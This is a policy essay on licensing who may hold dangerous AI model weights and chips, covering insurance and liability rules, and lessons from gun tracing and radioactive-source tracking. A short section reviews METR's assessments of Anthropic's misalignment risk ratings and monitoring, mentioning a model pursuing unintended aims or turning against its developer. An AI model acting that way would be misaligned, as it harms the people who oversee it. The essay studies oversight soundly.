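An applicant can satisfy a checklist without being safe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with filters against helping people make biological weapons in May 2025, but that the filters did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. In January 2026, an inspector could truthfully have ticked a box saying that the company had such filters. To find the gap, the inspector would have had to compare the conversations that went through the filters with all conversations.

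thezvi argues that rules which ignore an applicant's good or bad faith have to be much stricter for everyone, because they must also work against companies that look for loopholes. That is a real cost, but discretion also brings back the risk of favouritism, and a small university is less likely than a cloud company to have friends in the agency.

A regulator could limit both problems by setting minimum results and leaving the methods open. For instance, it could require a holder to notice a staged theft within an hour, whether by using a night team or an automatic alarm. Officials would then use their judgement mainly to set conditions, and would have to give written reasons for any refusal. Instead of reputation, the regulator could consider the applicant's past incidents and how quickly it reported them. This would be fairer to newcomers, which would have no record rather than a low mark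 from people who had never heard of them.

### What outsiders could confirm about Anthropic

All this assumes that an outsider can find out what happens inside a company. Recent reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how difficult that is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

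METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic had correctly rated the risk as low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The rating could get worse with the next model even if every control stayed in place, so a licensing official could be misled by taking "low risk" as praise for Anthropic's controls.

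Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official scoring the company from the public version would probably have rated its monitoring too highly.

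The evaluators saw extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have METR's main conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a question that even people who had seen the private evidence could not settle.

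Companies can also be wrong about themselves. Anthropic reported the three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth only after gathering transcripts to share with METR, because the first search had missed some tests with internet access. Preparing for an outside review therefore helped before the reviewers had read anything. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

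*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its reviews are critical enough to suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. A licensing agency could demand documents by law and refuse a licence if the company withheld them.

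California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. Those powers are of limited use to an agency without staff who can read the logs. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support California's approach but say that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standard claims about risk that others can "cleanly verify or falsify". This is a serious problem for a licence to release a model, which depends on whether the model is safe. A possession licence can depend on narrower claims, which an inspector can check by counting the accounts that can read the weights or trying to send a file out of the building. The inspector does not have to decide whether the model would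 ever turn against its developer.

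## How an applicant would show it can pay for harm

A holder that passes every security test may still have its weights stolen, and people harmed as a result would need compensation. The obvious purpose of a financial responsibility rule is to ensure they are paid, but economists have been at least as interested in how such a rule changes the holder's behaviour before any harm occurs.

### A holder with little to lose

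A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility cannot lose more than its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and spend too little on safety.

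Suppose a company with assets of $50 million holds the weights of a dangerous model. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody steals them and does $10 billion of damage. Better security would cost $2 million a year and halve that chance. (All these numbers are invented.) The security would reduce expected harm to society by 0.05% of $10 billion, or $5 million a year, so it is worth buying. But the company can lose only its $50 million, so the security would reduce its own expected loss by just $25,000 a year, and it will not buy the security if it considers only its own money.

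The same distortion affects the company's decision to hold the model at all. Without the extra security, the expected harm is $10 million a year, of which the company bears $50,000. If the model earns the company $1 million a year, the company will keep it, although society as a whole is $9 million a year worse off.

Now suppose the regulator requires the company to have a total of z dollars available for victims, counting both its insurance cover and its own remaining assets. An insurer charges a premium equal to the amount it expects to pay out, and lowers the premium if security improves. The company then buys the security if:

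z ≥ c / (p₀ − p₁)

Here c is the yearly cost of the precaution, p₀ is the chance of an accident without it, and p₁ is the chance with it. In the example, z must be at least $2 million / 0.0005, or $4 billion. At that level, better security cuts the premium from about $4 million to about $2 million, which just covers the cost of the security. If the regulator required the full $10 billion, the company would spend about $7 million a year on security and insurance, so it would give up a model that earned only $1 million.

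*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives a general model of how a holder's assets affect the care it takes. Let x be the amount the holder spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y the holder's assets. The socially best x minimises x + p(x)h. A holder with assets below h minimises x + p(x)y, so the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes. If holders must carry insurance of z, and premiums depend on the care they take, a holder with assets below z minimises x + p(x)z.

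The result depends on several assumptions. Courts must hold the company liable whether or not it was careless, and victims must be able to prove where the harm came from. The company must care only about its average losses, the harm must have a fixed size, and the insurer must add nothing for overheads or profit. Above all, the insurer must be able to see how careful the company is. If the insurer recognises only half the improvement in security, the required cover doubles to $8 billion. If it recognises less than 40%, even a $10 billion requirement will not persuade the company to buy the security.

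Insurance can slightly weaken a company's incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe that care at all. If the company pays a fixed premium of $4 million, it has $46 million left to lose, so the precaution is worth only $23,000 to it. Shavell finds that requiring holders to own a minimum amount of assets may be better in such cases, because this does not weaken the incentives of those who qualify.

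A much lower cover requirement can make holders take cheap precautions. If a $200,000 measure also halved the risk, a requirement of $400 million would be enough. A regulator that cannot get anyone to insure the whole $10 billion can therefore still require a smaller amount and get holders to take the cheapest precautions, which would be the worst ones to omit.

Some evidence from outside economic models suggests that this works. When Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds or similar guarantees, about 6% of them soon left the industry. Those that left were mostly small companies, often with poor environmental records, and the producers that stayed abandoned fewer wells. The economist Judson Boomhower published these findings in 2019, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites them as evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm.

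Requiring proof that a company can pay for harm is less useful where its own customers bear the harm. Shavell argues that customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product, which already gives the company a reason to make it safer. People harmed by stolen weights will mostly be strangers who never bought anything from the holder, so they can't put this pressure on it.

### Ways to prove that the money is there

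An applicant could offer any of six kinds of proof:

| Proof | Who pays victims, and when | Who bears the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer, once it accepts a claim or loses in court | The insurer, out of premiums | The policy excludes the accident, has too low a limit or has lapsed |
| Surety bond | A bonding company, if the holder does not pay | The holder, which must repay the bonding company | The amount is too small, or the bonding company disputes the claim |
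| Letter of credit | A bank, when the regulator presents the agreed documents | The holder, which must repay the bank | It expires before anyone draws on it |
| Parent guarantee | The parent company, if its subsidiary cannot pay | The parent | The same accident ruins both companies, or the parent has moved its assets |
| Self-insurance | The holder, from its own assets | The holder | The assets have lost value, or lenders have first claim on them |
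| Pooled fund | All the members, through a levy before or after the accident | The members | The fund is too small, or careful members pay for careless ones |

For chips, a bond is probably the best choice. Suppose a reseller wants to hold 500 chips worth $35,000 each. The regulator could ask for a bond of $17.5 million, payable if the reseller could not account for them. At an illustrative fee of 2%, the bond would cost $350,000 a year. The bonding company would want to check the reseller's accounts and perhaps take collateral first, so a shell company with no assets would have trouble getting a bond.

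Self-insurance is cheap for a rich company but particularly unreliable for an AI developer. Much of such a company's value lies in its software, its reputation and its ability to raise money from investors, and one serious accident could damage all three. Some large companies instead buy cover from a captive, an insurer that they own. Trout would not let captives satisfy an insurance requirement, because a captive has little reason to challenge its parent.

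A holder's insurance may also lapse before stolen weights cause harm. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, but a thief may keep the weights for three years before using them. By then the holder may have given up its licence and stopped paying premiums. A possession licence should therefore require cover that continues for some years after the holder deletes its copy.

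If an AI system's file leaks, victims may be unable to prove which of several holders lost it, and every holder's insurer will argue that it came from somebody else. Giving each holder a slightly different copy would help trace the leak. A pooled fund would avoid the dispute, because it could pay victims before anyone had identified the source.

### How nuclear plants and oil tankers do it

The US nuclear industry combines private insurance with a shared pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has extended to the end of 2065, the operator of a large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion.

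Most of that money would be collected from reactor operators only after an accident. They would pay no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. The Act also limits the industry's total liability to these two layers. Congress has promised to consider what else to do if damages exceed the limit, but it has not promised to pay. The operator of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, or about four times the American total.

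Operators have a good reason to watch one another, since each would have to help pay for the others' accidents. But the arrangement needs enough members. Six AI developers contributing $166 million each would raise only about $1 billion. To match the second nuclear layer, each would have to promise about $2.6 billion. The largest developers could afford this, but a university that held one copy of a model could not.

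*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes applying the nuclear liability model to AI. Developers would be liable without proof of fault for a defined class of "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout defends the limit on the grounds that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a higher limit backed by compulsory insurance would be an improvement.

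The proposal would also make liability exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer. That would make insurance simpler to arrange, but would work badly with a possession licence, because a cloud company that lost the weights through carelessness would owe victims nothing. In the nuclear scheme, the plant's operator pays, not the company that built the reactor. The closest equivalent for stolen weights would be to make the holder pay.

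An international treaty, the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, requires ships that carry more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo to have insurance or another financial guarantee. The required amount rises with the ship's size, up to 89.77 million special drawing rights (SDR, an international unit worth roughly $1.40), or about $125 million. A fund paid for by companies that receive oil by sea raises the total available for compensation to 203 million SDR, or about $285 million. In countries that have joined a further fund, the total is 750 million SDR, or just over $1 billion.

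Member countries must not let a covered tanker use their ports without a valid certificate of insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Both rules would suit AI. A seller could refuse to deliver chips or weights until the insurer confirmed the buyer's cover, and victims would not have to wait for the holder's bankruptcy case to finish.

An insurance certificate does not prove that an applicant is covered. Some tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil have sailed with papers from a Norwegian company that had no authority to sell insurance. An AI regulator should therefore confirm the cover with the insurer and check that the insurer is licensed and solvent.

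### What the AI proposals ask for

The 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy comes closest to a financial test for possession. According to thezvi, who supports compulsory insurance, the bill would let the new agency require insurance and score applicants on their insurance plans.

The bill does not set an amount of cover, so the agency would have to choose one. Proof of funds should be a condition for every applicant, and the insurance plan should not be just one factor among many, because high marks for other abilities would not help victims if the company went bankrupt.

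Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rely more on the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also wants legislators to require insurance for training and deploying advanced systems. A shorter account, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, says the required coverage would rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. Before training, it would depend on the capabilities the developer expected, and before deployment, on those that tests had found. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy could not go ahead. For a possession licence, the regulator could set the coverage according to the capabilities of the model the applicant wanted to hold.

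Weil combines this with strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove that the company was careless. Otherwise they would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and courts do not currently count "don't build the system" as one. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, stress that insurance complements clear liability rules and cannot replace them. A liability insurer does not have to pay for an accident if the company is not liable for it.

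Some catastrophes would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil would have courts address these risks after smaller accidents, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident with $100 million of harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million a year. To charge the developer for that risk when the smaller accident happens, a court would have to add $1 billion ($10 million / 0.01) in punitive damages to the $100 million in ordinary damages.

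The punitive damages may themselves be more than the company can pay. The company would need to insure against them too, and many US states restrict or forbid such insurance. The calculation also uses probabilities on which experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely, so Weil would award these damages only where the best precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

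The most recent proposal is a July 2026 model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The deaths, injuries or damage could come from one event or build up over 12 months.

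The bill does not require insurance, a bond or any other proof of funds. It partly makes up for this by letting victims recover the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, so they could choose the richest. But the suggested threshold for a frontier developer is 10^26 training operations, which would cost about $140 million at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier. A startup could spend most of its money on such a run and then be liable for billions it did not have.

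The bill would generally exempt hosts, distributors and accredited universities from liability, although they could still face claims under other laws. If a cloud company lost a closed model, victims could claim under this bill against the developer. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. These rules give developers a strong reason to choose carefully who receives a model, but give later holders much less reason to guard it.

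A companion bill on product liability would also let victims bring claims against distributors and deployers. The bill's summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), lists no requirement for proof of funds either.

### Compulsory insurance for robots

Robots are much easier to insure than frontier models because their accidents are usually small, visible and frequent enough to count. Suppose 10,000 delivery robots injure 20 people a year, at an average cost of $50,000 each. The expected cost is $1 million a year, or $100 per robot, and after a few years an insurer would know whether that figure was right.

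California already requires manufacturers to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance, before they test self-driving cars on public roads. In Britain, a 2018 act makes the car's insurer compensate victims first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

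In October 2020, three years after suggesting compulsory insurance for robots, the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems should be strictly liable and carry insurance. It proposed capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The European Commission's 2022 liability proposal left out compulsory insurance, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

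Compulsory insurance makes sense for robots in public places, where the people they injure have not agreed to the risk. The regulator should also set an amount of cover for the whole fleet. One bad software update could affect all 10,000 delivery robots in a fleet at once, and if 1% of them injured somebody that day, claims would total $5 million, five times as much as in a normal year.

### What insurers have offered and excluded

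According to Trout, insurance brokers in 2025 generally expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as wrong answers from chatbots and copyright claims. Few policies mentioned AI, so insurers were often covering these losses unintentionally because their wording was broad. Insurers noticed and began to write exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI.

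Some insurers did offer cover for AI risks. In 2025, the company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that could pay out if an AI system performed much worse than it had in earlier tests. That October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the hypothetical $10 billion accident.

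Cover for catastrophes is much harder to find. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told him that a few might sell frontier developers up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the maximum payout. He expects nobody to offer more than $500 million without intervention. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from compulsory insurance, but the prices he gives seem plausible for a risk with almost no claims history.

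At those prices, requiring proof of funds would exclude the company with $50 million instead of leading it to buy better security. In the simple model, the company needed $4 billion of cover before it would buy better security, and the fair premium was about $4 million. At 6%, the premium would be $240 million, nearly five times everything the company owned, so it would have to give up its AI model. That might be a good result given the risk the company posed, but the same price would also have excluded a careful company.

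Trout proposes to create the missing market by requiring insurance from only a few frontier developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. Their insurers would need a high financial strength rating and could not exclude the catastrophes the rule was meant to cover. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could force existing insurers to share the risk.

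Some of these developers are among the holders best able to pay. Trout thought in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a sudden $20 billion liability, but that it would probably bankrupt most AI startups, with Anthropic a possible exception. He has other reasons for wanting rich developers to carry insurance, including overconfident founders and the temptation to neglect safety in a race for customers. But the judgment-proof problem is more serious for small developers and for those who receive a model later, whom his proposal would leave out.

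### Risks that are hard to price

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to repeat the mistakes of cyber insurers, which had little data because companies seldom had to report attacks. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Cyber insurers did not foresee the surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and afterwards they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

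Insurance can encourage care even if the insurer doesn't know the exact risk, but the direction of its error matters a great deal. If the insurer thinks the $10 billion accident is ten times more likely than it is, better security appears to reduce the risk by half a percentage point, and the company will buy it if it must carry at least $400 million of cover. If the insurer thinks the accident is ten times less likely than it is, the company won't buy the security unless it must carry at least $40 billion of cover, which is four times the possible harm. Overpricing therefore keeps out some holders that ought to have a licence, while underpricing leaves careless holders officially licensed.

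Competition pushes insurers towards the second mistake, because a company that wants a licence will look for the cheapest policy that qualifies. A regulator can counter this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital and explain how they set their prices. Compulsory incident reports would also help. Schwarcz and Wolff support California's decision to require reports from AI developers partly because insurers could use the data.

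### Harm beyond any policy

Trout puts the practical limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. A pandemic could cost hundreds of times as much, and courts could not collect damages after human extinction. Weil points out in the magazine Noema that once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care whether the accident gets bigger.

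Trout has suggested that the government could insure such risks itself and charge developers a premium based on the danger. The premium would work more like a tax than insurance, since the government could not compensate everybody after the worst disasters. It could still discourage the most dangerous projects and pay for safety work in the meantime. But somebody would have to estimate the probability of a disaster, and developers would lobby hard for a low estimate.

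Compulsory insurance is therefore a poor substitute for security standards when the possible harm is this large. If an applicant cannot keep a model safe enough, the regulator should refuse it a licence even if it has $20 billion in the bank. Proof of funds is much more useful for accidents that cause between a few million and a few billion dollars of harm.

At every scale, government bodies need a different rule. Weil (2024) explains in *The Limits of Liability* that the law often shields them from claims and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. A treasury guarantee of its debts would not make a military laboratory more careful, so it would need inspection by someone outside its chain of command.

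### Small holders

A financial test can exclude people who would do more good than harm. Shavell gives an example in which an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of the people who want to take part would gain 5 from it, and the rest would gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should go ahead.

If the law requires everyone to own assets of at least 50, people who would gain only 5 stay out, because their expected liability is no longer less than their gain. But the rule also excludes people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. If the law instead requires insurance cover of 100, anyone with 10 can pay the premium. People who would gain only 5 still stay out, but far more of those who would gain 15 can take part. Insurance therefore excludes fewer small holders than a wealth test does, provided that insurers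 charge close to a fair price.

The case for strict requirements is stronger when holders can affect how much harm an accident does. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change Shavell's model so that care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. They find that it can then be best to ban people who could not pay for the harm. AI holders are partly in this position, because quick detection and a fast shutdown can limit the damage.

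A university that wants to study a dangerous model offline should not need the same cover as a cloud company with 12 data centres. The regulator could base the amount on the model's capabilities and the chance of theft, and let several universities buy one policy together. The model's developer could also guarantee the university's liability in return for the right to inspect the university's server. Shavell finds that making a second party liable in this way tends to improve care if that party can observe what the first is doing.

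### Insurers as inspectors

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers will inspect holders and refuse the careless ones, but cyber insurers mostly sent out questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the answers often missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. They also report that most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so customers who improved their security often saved little. Insurers that looked more closely risked losing business to competitors that asked fewer questions.

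An insurer can sometimes save more money by defending its customers well in court than by making them safer. After cyberattacks, some lawyers that insurers provided did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the information in a lawsuit. Insurers then had less evidence about which safeguards worked.

Trout accepts that insurers often supervise badly, but thinks the details of the market matter a lot. A specialised mutual with a handful of members could afford proper engineers and would not lose customers to a less demanding rival. Strict liability would also leave less to argue about in court. American nuclear operators have a specialised insurer that invests heavily in preventing accidents, though it deals with a few dozen plants whose technology changes slowly.

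The safest arrangement is probably for the insurer to pay claims and the regulator to carry out inspections. The regulator could give its inspection results to insurers so they would not have to rely on questionnaires. The insurer would have to tell the regulator about every claim and give at least 60 days' notice before cancelling a policy, so that the holder could find new cover or delete the weights under supervision.

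## How well such records and licences have worked for guns, medicines and radioactive material

No country has tried a possession licence for AI, so the best evidence on how one might work comes from goods that governments have tracked and licensed for years. The United States has some form of chain of custody for guns, strong radioactive sources and prescription medicines, and each fails at a different point.

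### How police trace a gun

Makers and importers must mark each gun with a serial number, and licensed dealers must record every gun they buy and sell. The dealer's record includes the serial number, the date the gun arrived, who supplied it and who received it, according to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF, 2023).

When police recover a gun, they send its markings to ATF's National Tracing Center. Staff there ask the maker or importer who bought the gun, then ask that company the same question, and so on until they reach the shop that sold it to a member of the public. Each business must answer within 24 hours. ATF (2026) says the centre handles more than 600,000 requests a year and roughly 75% produce a lead police can use.

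That figure comes from a fact sheet defending the centre, but ATF's detailed statistics are consistent with it. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) covers 1,922,577 guns that police submitted between 2017 and 2021. The centre found a buyer for 77% of them, and the yearly rate rose from 75% to 80%. Nearly a third of the failures happened because police had sent incomplete or invalid details of the gun. In more than a fifth, the dealer's record was missing. Others involved guns made before serial numbers became compulsory in 1968, or guns whose serial number was damaged or missing.

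A chip that proves its identity with a secret key would prevent the copying mistakes but not missing records, which are a serious risk in a trade with many short-lived resellers. Gun dealers who close must hand their records to ATF, which used those records to complete 46% of the traces that police requested in 2022 and 2023. If chip sellers keep their own records, the law should also require them to hand those records over when they close.

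### Where the trail ends

A trace normally stops at the first retail buyer. Federal law does not require a private person who sells an occasional gun to keep a record or check the buyer's background. If the gun later passes through a licensed dealer or pawnbroker, the trace may identify another buyer. Otherwise, police have to find the first buyer and ask what happened to the gun.

Half of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer had been sold more than about three and a half years before police recovered them, which leaves plenty of time for private sales. Police recovered 9% within three months of the sale, which ATF treats as a possible sign of trafficking because the buyer may have bought the gun for someone else.

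The same problem would affect chips if any seller in the chain could leave a sale unreported. Suppose each transfer has an independent chance r of being recorded. The chance that the record is complete after k transfers is then r^k. A chip that goes from the factory to a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and a data centre changes hands four times, so even with 90% reporting, the chance of a complete record is 0.9^4, or about 66%. For guns, r is close to 1 until the first retail sale and, in much of the country, close to 0 for private sales after it.

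Some guns never enter the chain of records because people assemble them at home from parts or a kit, often with no serial number. Police submitted 1,629 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, although ATF says part of the increase came from officers learning to recognise them. Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, used ATF data to count 92,702 between 2017 and 2023, about 4% of all crime guns traced. People cannot make advanced AI chips at home, but model weights are a much bigger problem for ownership records than guns are, because any holder can make another copy without tools or parts.

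Gun tracing also requires a recovered gun, which police usually find at a crime scene or on someone they arrest. American investigators may never get hold of a chip smuggled into a Chinese data centre, so tracing recovered chips would help mainly with shipments that customs officers seize. The chip proposals therefore rely on audits and location checks, which gun tracing does not use.

### 921 million records and no register

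In 1986, Congress prohibited "any system of registration" of guns, gun owners or gun sales. But it also required dealers who went out of business to send their records to ATF, which had nearly 921 million of them by November 2021, 94% of them digital. In *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*, Schlangen (2026) estimates that the total has since passed a billion.

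Another law forbids ATF to search these records by name. In 2024, the agency's director at the time said ATF had paid to have the search function removed from its copy of Adobe Acrobat. Gun rights groups still call the collection an illegal register. Schlangen adds that an AI model with access to these records and other federal data might reveal who owns which guns without anyone building a register, though the paper does not claim that the government has used AI this way.

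Because of these restrictions, ATF can start with a gun and look for its buyer, but it cannot start with a person and list that person's guns. A chip regulator would need to search in both directions. An inspector has to know every chip that a company is supposed to have before visiting its data centre, and an official has to know how many chips a buyer already holds before approving a sale. Congress would therefore have to allow for chips what it has prohibited for guns. That should be easier when the owners are mostly companies, but a register of household robots might face the same opposition.

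### What purchase licences did to gun deaths

Some US states require a licence to buy a handgun, which is closer to the AI proposals than tracing is. Connecticut introduced a licence in 1995 that required buyers to take a safety course and undergo a background check before going to a shop. In 2007, Missouri repealed a law that had required buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff.

Researchers have used Connecticut's licensing law and Missouri's repeal of its own to estimate what licences do. They usually compare the state with a weighted average of other states, with the weights chosen so that the average matches the state before its law changed. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Kara Rudolph and colleagues estimated in 2015 that Connecticut's law had reduced gun homicides by 40% in its first ten years. In 2020, Alexander McCourt and colleagues extended the period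 to 2017 and estimated a reduction of about 28%, along with about 33% fewer gun suicides. They also estimated that Missouri's repeal had raised gun homicides by about 47% and gun suicides by about 23%.

These effects are large, but critics have good reasons to doubt their exact size. Rhode Island made up nearly three-quarters of the comparison in the 2015 study, so an unusual run of killings in that one small state would have made Connecticut's law look better than it was. Missouri expanded the right to use force in self-defence in the same year as its repeal, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. RAND, which grades the research on American gun laws, has not given the evidence on purchase licences its highest grade.

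Tracing data offer some support for the Missouri result. The share of Missouri's crime guns that were first sold in the state rose from about 56% in 2006 to 72% in 2012, as one would expect if traffickers no longer had to bring guns in from elsewhere. By contrast, studies of states that required only a background check at the time of sale, such as California, have generally not found a clear fall in gun homicides. A licence that makes buyers deal with officials in person may deter people who buy guns for somebody else.

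That part of the effect could carry over to chips, because a front company's director might also hesitate to sit through an interview. The effect on suicide would not, since part of it probably comes from delaying people in a crisis, and buyers don't order 2,000 chips on impulse. Researchers also could not do a similar study of AI catastrophes. They could measure the effect of the gun laws only because there were thousands of deaths a year to count. For AI, they would have to use substitutes, such as the number of missing chips or the results of staged attempts to evade the rules.

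### Tracking radioactive sources

Radioactive sources are small sealed capsules used to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. A holder needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 40 states that have taken over licensing. NRC's *Licensing of Medical, Industrial, and Academic Uses of Nuclear Materials* explains that applicants must describe their facilities, their users' qualifications and their plans for radiation protection.

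For a long time, the US government licensed holders of radioactive material without tracking what they held. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2003 that nobody knew how many sealed radioactive sources were in the country, because regulators counted licensees and not sources. Holders had reported more than 1,300 cases of lost, stolen or abandoned sources since 1998, although they recovered most of them.

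Congress ordered a tracking system for radioactive sources in 2005. NRC (2006) requires makers to give each tracked source a unique serial number. Holders must report by the end of the next business day whenever they make, send, receive, take apart or dispose of one, and must compare their stock with the official record once a year. The system launched in January 2009, less than four years after the law (GAO, *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, 2022).

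The system is fairly small. It covers more than 76,000 sources and about 1,400 holders, according to an undated NRC page. In April 2026, NRC (2026) expected 17,825 reports a year, or about 13 per holder.

The American system for tracking radioactive material stays small by covering only the top two of five international categories. The categories are based on the smallest amount of material that could permanently injure somebody. Category 1 starts at 1,000 times that amount, category 2 at ten times and category 3 at the amount itself. Canada also tracks every movement only for categories 1 and 2, but its register includes weaker sources. At the end of 2025, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission had 202,838 sources on record, more than half of them in categories 3 to 5.

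Before transferring radioactive material in categories 1 and 2, a seller must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an online system. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* puts these transfers at about 11,000 a year, or 30 a day. The online system can compare the licence with what the buyer already holds. For category 3, the seller may accept a copy of the licence from the buyer.

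### Three undercover tests

GAO's investigators have exploited that difference three times. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how they set up two companies that existed only on paper and applied for a licence for each. The NRC asked one company for a few corrections by phone and fax, then posted it a genuine licence four weeks after the application. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity and faxed it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as requested, at a bulk discount.

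The other company had applied to a state regulator, whose examiner said she would visit its office before issuing a licence. There was no office, so the investigators withdrew the application. The NRC briefly suspended its licensing programme when it heard the results and then tightened its guidance on visits.

For the second test, GAO invented three companies and rented an empty building for each, but did not try to make the buildings look like working businesses. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), officials visited all three and refused two of the companies a licence. At the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances, and the company got its licence. The investigators again altered the licence, and sellers agreed to supply several category 3 quantities that would together have reached category 2.

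Because there were only three attempts, the true chance of a fake company getting through could be anywhere from 1% to 90%. The tests are more useful for showing how the failures happened. Four of the fake companies would have faced a visit. Requiring one stopped three of them, including the company that withdrew, and the fourth got through because the visitor did not look hard enough.

In the third test, the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one. They sent copies to two American vendors, who accepted payment and shipped category 3 sources of a type used in oil wells. GAO says that the investigators inspected the boxes on arrival and refused delivery, so the material never left the shipper's control. The NRC acknowledges that the tracking system could not have caught the investigators, because it does not cover category 3.

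A foreign vendor caught GAO's buyers by phoning the state regulator to check their licence, although no American rule required the call and the vendor stood to lose the sale. The regulator saw that the licence was fake and called the FBI, which contacted GAO. In the two successful purchases, the licence alone had not exposed the fraud.

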